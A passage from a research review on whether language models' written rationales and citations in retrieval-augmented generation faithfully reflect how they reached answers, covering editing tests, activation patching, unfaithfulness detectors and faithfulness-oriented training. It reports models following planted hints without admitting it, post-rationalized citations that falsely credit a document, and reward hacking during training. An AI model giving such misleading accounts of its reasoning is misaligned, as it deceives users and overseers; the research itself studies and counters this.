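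When a model's reasoning helps predict its answers, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasoning caused them. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the improvement apparently came from information about the passage. For instance, one rationale included the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help anyone predict how a careful reader would answer.

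For InstructRAG, inserting a mistake into the rationale would be more informative than cutting text from it. An experimenter could change the river to the Medway in the rationale and to the Trent in document 2, delete the rest of the rationale, and let the model finish. A conclusion of "Medway" would suggest that the answer came from the rationale, "Trent" from the passage, and "Thames" from memory. The experimenter would have to score only the conclusion, not the whole output. A model might still reject a false river as implausible, as in the value-swapping test.

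### Edited rationales over retrieved passages

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, ran the cutting and mistake tests on rationales over retrieved text, using models that they prompted but did not train. The passages contained planted errors. The prompt told the model to state the answer that the passage implied, state its own answer, compare the two, identify the premise behind any conflict, and resolve it. They measured sensitivity as the relative loss of accuracy:

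sensitivity = (accuracy with the original text − accuracy with the altered text) / accuracy with the original text

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 78.1% of questions correctly with its rationale intact, 32.6% after a cut and 28.0% after a mistake was inserted. These relative drops in accuracy, or sensitivities, are 58% and 64%. Changing the rationale evidently affected the answers. But the model scored 63.0% when it had the passages and wrote no rationale, and 44.7% without passages. Accuracy was therefore lower with a damaged rationale than with none, so the loss of useful reasoning can't explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues caution that a cut may break the expected output format.

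The prompt also raised accuracy on three Claude models, by 2.2 to 4.6 points, but their answers were not highly sensitive to the same edits. So similar accuracy gains can come with different degrees of dependence on the text.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how a rationale affects a model that reads it. DeepSeek answered 400 questions that require combining facts, and wrote a rationale for each answer. The same model, in a second call, then received the passages, the proposed answer and a version of the rationale. It returned a final answer and judged whether the evidence supported it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that differed from those with the original rationale, as a range across three benchmarks.

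| Version of the rationale | Answers changed | Judgements of support changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1–3 | 3–14 |
| Paraphrased | 0–1 | 1–4 |
| One name, date or relation replaced | 2–15 | 34–55 |
| Rewritten to imply another answer | 9–30 | 35–51 |

The second call included a proposed answer, which the model could simply repeat. When Zhang and Wu withheld that answer on 100 HotpotQA questions, the two kinds of false rationale changed 13% and 22% of the answers, up from 2% and 9%. With the passages present, a false rationale still left most answers unchanged.

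The larger effect on the judgements of support came partly from the instructions, which told the model to check the rationale as well, so a single yes-or-no verdict covered both the answer and the rationale. Without that instruction, false rationales changed 10% to 22% of the judgements. When Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately on HotpotQA, the model still judged 84% to 90% of the answers supported but accepted only 11% to 12% of the false rationales. The experiment shows how a rationale affects a model that reads it, which may differ from how it affected the model that wrote it.

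### When the model corrects the mistake

A model that keeps its answer after a mistake is inserted into its rationale may have ignored the rationale, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models trained to reason at length often correct such mistakes. They altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models at five points, using 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. The seven kinds of alteration included a wrong step, an invented fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase. Each model then continued its altered text eight times.

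In most settings, the models still answered nearly all the problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. For example, after a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Someone checking only the final answer would take this as evidence that the reasoning didn't matter, even though the model had responded to the mistake in writing.

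The written doubt seems to help cause the recovery. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after unrelated text inserted near the start raised the share of problems that passed this majority test by 20.5 points. Paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt, the models continued in the more confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. A loss after paraphrasing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original wording contained a hidden code. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrasing harmless in an older model.

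A model's written correction also doesn't establish whether an inserted step affected its answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a case in which a model explicitly rejected an inserted step but still changed its final choice. In another, the model went back to its original assumption without mentioning the inserted one.

These high recovery rates may not apply to InstructRAG. Every model could solve the problems used, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct has no comparable training in long, self-checking reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the small ones lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when arithmetic errors were inserted.

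Barez and colleagues also note that a model might never write the edited text itself, and that unusual input can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the edited step. A changed answer is then as hard to interpret as an unchanged one.

### Steps that change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial text by letting the model continue its own reasoning many times. They stop after each step, sample 50 continuations, and count how many reach the answer the model originally gave. The importance of a step is

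A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding the step. If 26 of 50 continuations reach the answer before a step and 47 of 50 after it, the step scores 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Du and colleagues found a step of about this size in a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have assigned the wrong coordinates to a point, and it found a sign error. An earlier, similarly worded step, in which it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, changed nothing.

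Only about 2% of steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working on mathematics. Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify these steps by reading the text. Even after training for the task, these readers did poorly on solutions that ended in a correct answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important, only 8% to 16% had changed the answer's chances, when the highest possible score given measurement noise was 72%. They scored 55% to 60% on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

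A step can score zero and still be necessary. When a model evaluates a logical expression, it may have to work out one part before it can finish. If it does so in every continuation, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of the answer. Similarly, in the Tower Bridge example, if all 50 continuations started before the rationale name the Thames, no sentence of the rationale can score above zero, even if the model uses document 2 each time.

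### Blocking access to the rationale

Jia and colleagues turn sufficiency, completeness and necessity into measurements that leave the text unchanged. For sufficiency, a separate model reads only the reasoning C, and they measure its uncertainty about the answer A. For the other two properties, they block the model's attention while it produces the answer, so that it can't look directly at either the prompt P or the reasoning. They then measure how far its predictions move:

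completeness: D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), where lower is better

necessity: D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), where higher is better

Suppose the model gives "Thames" a probability of 90% and "Sacramento River" 10%. If blocking the rationale changes these to 50% each, the necessity score is about 0.53 bits. If document 2 is enough to keep the prediction at 90% with the rationale blocked, the score is zero. Blocking the passages may also change nothing if the rationale names the Thames. Both scores would then be zero, and we couldn't tell from them whether the model had relied on the passage or the rationale.

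Jia and colleagues also use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. They compare the prompt's share of the total estimated effect with the reasoning's share. They did not test any of these measures on retrieval, where a prompt with five long passages would contain many more tokens than a short rationale. That difference in length could raise the prompt's share regardless of what the model relied on.

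To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B ranked as more faithful on the sufficiency and gradient measures, but less faithful on the necessity score based on blocking. They conclude that this necessity score is unreliable. The disagreement may also come from the comparison itself, because mentioning a hint is different from depending on the written reasoning.

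They then tried four ways of changing how reinforcement learning updates the weights, without changing the rewards. In the most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often.

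Jia and colleagues also changed the hint's number in either the prompt or the reasoning, and compared how far each change moved the answer. Ordinary training made the copy in the prompt increasingly dominant. With three of the four methods, the copy in the reasoning influenced the answer at least about as much as the copy in the prompt. The experiment is similar to the test with different rivers in document 2 and the rationale, and it shows that training can change which copy a model relies on.

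The most consistent method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without any hints. When Jia and colleagues later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as one with ordinary training. But the training made the hints' influence visible in the model's reasoning, which reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where the model followed one.

### Whether the question needs the reasoning

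Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning should not count as an explanation of a model's behaviour without separate checks. A model can reach an answer by several internal routes at once, and the text describes at most one of them. If an edit blocks that route, the model may still reach the same answer by another, which would explain why removing a step often doesn't change the answer. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation.

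If the answer stays the same after a step is removed from the rationale, that is also weaker evidence against the rationale when the model can reach the answer in more than one way. The step may have helped produce the original answer even if the model could have reached it another way. The same is true of a retrieved passage.

The main reply, which Barez and colleagues discuss, is that a model sometimes can't do a task without writing out the steps, so the text is part of the computation and the answer has to depend on it. The results on AQuA support this. Du and colleagues also found that solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the probability of the answer, while solutions to easier problems contained one less often. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may matter more on difficult tasks and recommend judging it task by task.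 The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to trust the text when nobody has checked whether the task requires it.

Most short factual questions can be answered without written reasoning. Someone who has document 2 can name the river under Tower Bridge at once, and a model may know it without the document. On PopQA, Llama-3-Instruct without rationale training did nearly as well from passages alone as the version trained on rationales, so most of the questions it gets right probably don't require one. The school science questions in Lanham and colleagues' study were similar, and the rationale rarely changed the answer. Questions that combine several facts are more likely to need a rationale. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, a rationale that implied another answer changed 30% of the answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 9% on HotpotQA, which also requires combining facts.

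A rationale can be true even if the model didn't need it to produce its answer. Suppose a model finds the Thames in document 2 before it writes anything, and its rationale reports this correctly. An editing test would give the same result for this rationale as for one that wrongly credits document 2 for a fact the model remembered.

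## Studies of the network's internals

Taking the river's name from document 2 should involve different computations inside the network than recalling it from the weights. Several groups have therefore examined the values that a model computes as it reads or writes.

### Copying values from one run into another

A model like Llama keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. If x_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the heads add and m_l is what the feed-forward layer adds, then

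x_l = x_{l−1} + a_l + m_l.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a passage can't influence an answer without it. Feed-forward layers hold much of what the model learned in training. Researchers therefore often describe attention as reading and the feed-forward layers as memory.

Activation patching tests which of these parts affect an output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". An experimenter saves the internal values from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and replaces one part's output with the saved value. If this makes "Paris" more likely, that part carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test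 does not detect parts that handle what they share, such as English grammar.

Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether a part of the network is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that part. If the behaviour needs two attention heads together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back and breaking one changes nothing. Some networks also have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. An unchanged output after disabling a head is therefore as ambiguous as an unchanged output after deleting a passage.

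### How Llama decides to add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss used patching to trace what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation after an answer. They gave the model each question twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

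They measured the model's preference for citing as the gap D between the scores it gave to an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and to a full stop. The effect of a patch is

score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant).

If D is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises D from −4 to 0 scores 0.5, meaning it restored half of the preference.

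The earliest important step happens at the word "Uganda" in the document, where the first feed-forward layer adds information about the name. The network then passes this information to the same word in the question. Although the question's text is identical in both runs, copying the internal value at that word between runs could restore or break the citation. The value appears to record that the document mentions the same country.

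Many heads and feed-forward layers between layers 10 and 20 then contribute. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. One would expect this pattern if several conditions must hold together. Later parts of the network raise the score of the opening bracket or lower that of the full stop, but the measure can't distinguish these two effects.

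Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the outputs of the parts they had found. Multiplying these outputs by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. Across the whole dataset, however, strengthening the parts also slightly increased the citations to irrelevant documents, so they partly control how readily the model cites in general.

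Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. This fits the planted-word tests, in which a few copied words could attract a citation. But patching finds only the parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and here the documents were about different countries. In this dataset, a matching name is also a good sign that the document holds the answer. Testing a sentence such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would show whether the name alone is enough, but they don't report such a test.

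### Whether citing runs in parallel to answering

Abbas and colleagues cite this work as finding that the model generates citations in parallel to its answers. Van Dort and Heuss do write that a citation "can be generated by a separate, heuristic-based process". Their evidence is that the internal value at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. They had expected that value to be central if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

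The rest of their results fit the claim less well. They also report a cluster of effects at the last tokens of the answer, and they describe a correct answer as necessary for the citation. Strengthening the same parts on 6,808 HotpotQA questions raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which should not have happened if those parts served only citation. The number of questions with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations also rose, but only from 4 to 124.

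Abbas and colleagues state in their conclusion that they never mapped the parts that produce the answer, so they could not check for overlap. Their experiment therefore suggests parallel processing as a hypothesis, but they present it as more settled than it is.

Even if the hypothesis is right, an individual citation could be faithful. The model might take "Kampala" from the document by one route and decide to cite the document by another. The document would then have caused the answer, as Wallat and colleagues' definition requires. But the second route would produce the same citation if the model had instead remembered the capital.

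### A strong contribution from memory

If memory and reading simply compete, a strong contribution from memory should be a sign of a bad citation. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found the opposite. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write long reports from up to 15 documents, and they examined the internal values at each citation number. They calculated four scores:

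- **Contextual alignment:** how similar the vector at the citation is to those of the document tokens that the heads attend to.
- **Attention to the first token:** the share of attention that goes to the very start of the input. Dassen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is combining information.
- **Parametric force:** the length of the feed-forward update, ‖m_l‖.
- **Pathway alignment:** the cosine of the angle between a_l and m_l, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

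For example, with vectors of only two numbers, an attention update of (3, 0) and a feed-forward update of (0, 4) give a parametric force of 4 and a pathway alignment of 0.

In both models, correct citations had higher parametric force and more attention to the first token. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its memory to corroborate what the documents state. This is plausible, since a model should more easily recognise a passage containing a fact it has already learned. Tighidet and colleagues' finding that models read familiar material better is consistent with this.

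But a citation counted as "correct" if a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged that the cited document supported the statement. A post-rationalized citation can also meet that standard, and it would probably show a strong contribution from memory, so the result doesn't favour corroboration over post-rationalization.

It is also doubtful that parametric force measures memory. Dassen and colleagues measure it when the model chooses "1" or "2" as the citation number, not when it states the fact. Feed-forward layers also do more than recall facts. In van Dort and Heuss's experiment, one such layer helped match the document to the question.

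The other two scores were less consistent. In the smaller model, both were higher for correct citations. In the larger one, the direction of the difference depended on which of three classifiers Dassen and colleagues used, because the procedure selected different features for each. Pathway alignment was higher for correct citations with two classifiers and lower with the third, which was the most accurate. The researchers infer that larger models shift from agreement between the pathways to a division of labour. The support for this is weak, because it comes from only two models and the result changes sign with the classifier.

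The best version detected unsupported citations with an AUROC of 0.737 on the larger model. A much simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its own text, reached 0.670. Only a third of the citations that the best version flagged were unsupported.

### Parts that carry a passage into the answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for the parts through which a passage affects the answer itself. They first find the sentence that matters most by removing each sentence c_i in turn from the context C and measuring how far the model's predictions move:

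score(c_i) = Σ_j JSD(p(r_j | C, q), p(r_j | C without c_i, q))

Here q is the question, r_j is the j-th token of the answer, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 bit for completely different ones. They then repeat the comparison inside the network by translating the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer into a prediction of the next word and measuring how much that prediction changes when the most important sentence is missing.

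In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the heads that changed most were mainly in the upper layers. Feed-forward layers in the middle and upper parts of the network also changed a lot, and they may supply knowledge needed to interpret the passage. For example, when asked how many wings a mosquito has, the smallest Qwen2 model answered "two", and the key sentence in its passage mentioned "a pair of wings". The probability of "two" rose sharply after the feed-forward steps in the last two layers. The passage supplied the fact, but the model needed knowledge of English, stored in its weights, to turn "a pair" into "two".

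In one check of their ranking, Li and colleagues disabled parts of the smallest model one at a time, and disabling those with high scores tended to do more damage. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads changed the predictions by 2.23 on their measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random results varied by 0.76, though, so this difference isn't decisive. They also ran a more practical test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, using 200 HotpotQA questions. Damping the five highest-ranked heads and feed-forward layers whenever they pushed away from the answer lowered the rate of answers that contradicted the evidence from 13.4% to 8.2%. Damping random ones lowered it only to 12.7%.

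Li and colleagues propose that a system should report that it used no passage if no sentence has a noticeable score. But redundant passages can hide each other's influence, as in other tests that delete text. Dassen and colleagues also call the translation of internal values into words unreliable, at least in the simple form Li and colleagues use.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

None of these studies examines a written explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, come closer. They had Gemma 2 models answer a question and then explain the answer. For each input word and layer, they used patching to measure the effect on the answer and, separately, on the explanation. This produces two grids of numbers, C_a and C_e, and their score is the similarity between them:

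causal faithfulness = cos(C_a, C_e)

The score is high if the same words, at the same layers, influence both texts. On a set of commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.18 in its basic version and 0.39 in the version trained to follow instructions. The difference was smaller for the 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.34 and 0.37.

The score might expose post-rationalization in retrieval, though Yeo and colleagues did not test it on retrieved passages. If a model's answer that Berlin is the capital comes from training, the answer should depend mostly on the word "Germany" in the question, while a sentence about document 1 should depend on document 1. The score also does not account for what the explanation says. If a professor's opinion drove both the answer and the explanation, the score would be high even if the explanation never mentioned the professor.

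### A detector and its labels

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal values. They divide a chain of thought into five stretches and average the vectors in each stretch at every layer. They associate each vector with words by estimating how it affects what the model writes later. They compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question to find the words most associated with faithful reasoning. The classifier classifies a new text by how strongly its vectors align with those words, at which layers, and how the alignment changes along the text.

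The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Texts | What made a text "unfaithful" | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | It followed a planted hint without admitting it | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | Annotators' reading | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | Annotators' reading | 71.9 | 68.8 |
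| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 389 | Annotators' reading | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | Annotators' reading | 64.1 | 62.1 |

The labels for the last four datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two annotators read each chain of thought and looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often a skipped step or a one-sided explanation. Shen and colleagues say that nobody can observe the model's real reasoning path, so they use these signs as a substitute. The annotators agreed closely, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that a text with a skipped step misreports how the model got its answer.

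The labels also partly follow correctness. In Shen and colleagues' counts, annotators judged 52% of the texts with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. Labelling all texts with wrong answers unfaithful and all others faithful would give a balanced accuracy of about 64% on these counts. Wang and colleagues' classifier averages 72% with Qwen3 and 70% with Llama, so part of its success could come from detecting poor answers.

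BonaFide has a firmer basis, since the experimenters planted the hint and kept only the answers that followed it. But its labels depend on the text's wording, specifically whether it admits using the hint. Two of the words that best separated faithful from unfaithful texts were "text" and "provided", which are naturally associated with reasoning that mentions something in the prompt, so the classifier may be detecting the admission itself.

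The results are also hard to treat as evidence of how a rationale was produced, because Wang and colleagues recorded how Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B processed finished texts. In the four annotated datasets, those texts came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-4B wrote none of them, yet its internal values predicted the labels slightly better on average than those of Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote some. This suggests that the signal comes from the text and how a model processes it. The signal may still be useful for finding suspicious explanations, but it can't show what happened inside GPT-4o-mini when it generated them.

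### What looking inside adds

Internal evidence could in principle settle the Berlin case. Abbas and colleagues did not test attention or hidden vectors, which might show where an answer came from when output probabilities did not. Patching can also show that a particular part of the network affects the output, while a detector only finds a correlation.

No study has yet used these advantages to separate the two cases. Finding a part of the network that affects the answer also doesn't show what that part does. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that a hidden value that changes the answer may contain the answer, or may only direct later layers to where the answer is stored.

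The findings also come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Van Dort and Heuss traced citations in one model with one document at a time, and most of the other experiments used models below 10 billion parameters. Apart from the reports in *FACTUM*, the work on passages covers questions with short factual answers. Some broad patterns may hold across models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it covers use different heads for recalling facts and for understanding a text. But the individual heads differ between models. The head in layer 15 that mattered so much for citing in Llama has no counterpart with the same number and role in Qwen. Even within Llama, fine-tuning on rationales might change what a head does, and none of these studies examined a model trained with InstructRAG.

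## Training aimed at faithfulness itself

In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, rewards for correct answers did not make search agents' citations more faithful. Several groups have therefore put faithfulness into the training objective, but they mean different things by it. Some reward a rationale whose parts agree with one another and with the passages. One method trains a model to follow its passages when they contradict its memory. Others reward explanations that match how the model behaves when its input changes. (Peng and colleagues' skeletons and the restricted weight updates of Jia and colleagues have related aims, but neither adds a reward for faithfulness.)

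### Rewards for support and consistency

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with a method they call CRAFT. The model receives a question and a fixed set of documents, some of them irrelevant. It writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. GRPO then rewards each attempt with up to four points:

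- **Format:** one point if all the parts are present and in order.
- **Answer:** one point for an exact match with the correct answer.
- **Citations:** one point if the model lists exactly the documents that the dataset marks as necessary, and half a point if it lists at least one of them.
- **Judgement:** the share of four checks that the text passes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, leads to the answer, and makes claims that the cited documents support.

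If an attempt has the right format and answer, lists one irrelevant document, and passes three of the four checks, it earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 3.25 points.

The checks can catch errors that an answer reward misses. One question required the average income in the home country of the creator of *MacGruder and Loud*. The untrained model identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, confused him with someone else, and concluded that he was English, but still gave the correct American figure. The trained model identified Spelling, then his home country as the United States, and then gave the figure.

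Liu and colleagues tested the trained models by having the same judge decide, yes or no, whether each new rationale was consistent overall. The table gives percentages for HotpotQA.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct, before | Correct, after | Judged consistent, before | Judged consistent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.0 | 46.4 | 14.6 | 60.3 |
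| 3 billion | 32.6 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.5 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

The middle-sized models' gains look larger than they are, because before training these models could rarely produce the four-part format. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model for only an answer, it scored 35.8%, about 11 points below its score after training. The 7-billion-parameter model already followed the format 94% of the time before training, so its gains are more informative.

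The judge's reward contributed little to those gains. On MuSiQue, another benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the judge passed 58.5% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's rationales. Training with rewards for format, citations and correct answers alone raised this to 82.0%, and adding the judge's reward raised it to 83.9%. Some of the improvement carried over to questions about news articles, which were not in the training data. On those questions, the share of consistent rationales rose from 19.0% to 48.7%, and accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.5%.

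The smallest model's results raise doubts about what the verdict measures. When Liu and colleagues trained it with a simpler format that left out the plan, it gave no exactly correct answers on any of the three benchmarks, yet the judge passed 84% to 91% of its rationales. With another format, its outputs never had the required structure, and the judge still passed 41% to 50% of them. A model could pass by copying a sentence from a document and drawing a trivial conclusion from it.

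Human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of the individual checks in 500 rationales from the 7-billion-parameter model. But the annotators saw only the same text as the judge, and Liu and colleagues say that their measure describes the text; they do not claim that it recovers the model's underlying computation.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rewards to search agents in a method called VERITAS. It measures three kinds of agreement: whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. On HotpotQA, the agents Search-R1 and DeSA-7B were almost equally accurate (43.3% and 42.4%), but Search-R1's reasoning used the retrieved text properly in 56.4% of cases and DeSA-7B's in only 16.0%.

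An agent may need little of its written reasoning to answer correctly. A version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for format had an accuracy of 48.8% on Natural Questions, against 48.0% for the ordinary version. But its answer appeared in the preceding reasoning only 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary version. It often ignored the documents in its reasoning and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. It evidently found many answers without writing them out first.

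Zhou and colleagues trained their own version of Search-R1 with the reward

R = R_answer + 0.05 R_passages + 0.02 R_reasoning.

The reward R_answer is 1 when the answer is exactly correct. R_passages depends on whether the reasoning uses the retrieved text, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements. R_reasoning depends on whether the answer appears in the last stretch of reasoning. The training has no reward for the searches, which already followed from the reasoning in most cases.

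Averaged over seven benchmarks, five of which were not in the training data, use of the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. The share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, use of the retrieved text barely changed (34.9% to 35.6%).

Both final measures were also training rewards. The same model scored the reasoning in training and in the test, so the results can't show whether the agent used its passages more or learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly. The results also depended on when Zhou and colleagues began rewarding use of the passages. When they rewarded it from the start, without the reward for R_reasoning, measured use reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. When they introduced the reward after the first pass through the training data, measured use reached 69.7% and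 accuracy 44.7%. They describe the early version as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Why these rewards can favour a false account

As in the Berlin example, a model that answers from memory can write the same rationale as one that takes the answer from a document, so a judge given only the text has to accept both.

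When a model answers from memory, CRAFT's rewards can favour post-rationalization over an accurate report. Suppose a model answers "the Thames" from memory and truthfully writes that it used no document. It loses the citation point and fails the check that requires the reasoning to cite a listed document. If it falsely credits document 2 instead, it can earn all four points.

When the model doesn't know the answer to a question, these rewards may still make it more likely to take the answer from the documents. But neither study tested this by altering the passages or the rationale.

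### Training a model to follow its passages

*Does the model use its passages?* is a different target, and one that changed passages can test. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents a method, ProbeRAG, that trains models to follow text that contradicts what they remember. It has three stages:

- GPT-4o splits the passages into single-fact statements, and the system keeps the ten most similar to the question.
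- A small classifier reads the model's hidden values for each statement and predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. The system puts tags around those that do.
- Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer from the passages and to pay more attention to the tagged statements.

The fine-tuning loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_text + λ L_attention,

where L_text is the ordinary loss for reproducing the training answers and λ is 0.1. L_attention is the average of 1 − α_ij, where α_ij is how much attention a token i pays to a token j in a tagged statement. If that attention averages 0.2, L_attention is 0.8, and training pushes it down.

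The training data come from ConFiQA, a dataset in which most passages contradict what models have already learned. These passages force the model to take its answer from the text. The choice responds to earlier findings that training a model on answers it has already learned makes it rely more on memory. Those findings are relevant to InstructRAG, since many of its training passages presumably agree with what Llama-3 had already learned.

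The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, where "correct" means the answer that the passages imply.

| Version | ConFiQA, single facts | ConFiQA, several contradictions | FaithEval | SQuAD with altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with passages | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained without the attention loss | 86.4 | 80.4 | 50.9 | 40.2 |
| Full method | 91.7 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

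On new ConFiQA questions, training on contradictory passages without the attention loss produced most of the gain. On the other two benchmarks, this training made the model score lower than it had before. The full method's gains extended to those benchmarks, but on FaithEval, removing any one of its three stages put this model below its untrained score.

More attention to the conflicting text also doesn't mean the model uses it better. When λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, Llama's attention to the tagged statements increased from 0.11 to 0.44, while its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 48.2%.

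These tests provide better causal evidence than a judge's verdict, because a model that gives the altered fact can't have remembered it. But they reward a model for repeating falsehoods. One FaithEval passage gives faster construction as the main benefit of testing building designs for earthquakes, and the trained model earns credit for repeating this. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o rejected a document that gave an implausible dose of olanzapine, and training of this kind might stop a model from doing so. All three benchmarks contain conflicts, so the results don't show how the training affects accuracy with ordinary passages.

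ProbeRAG scores only answers, not rationales. If it makes a model rely on its passages more often, a rationale that credits a passage for the answer should be true more often. The training would then improve faithfulness by changing how the model answers, without teaching it to describe its own behaviour.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A rationale can also earn its reward by helping someone predict what the model will do next. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, developed a method of this kind for chains of thought without retrieved passages. Each round works as follows:

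1. **Make a pair of inputs.** One version of a question includes a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the other does not.
2. **Run the model on both.** The model reasons about each version and answers it.
3. **Ask a simulator.** A second language model sees the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answers without the cue.
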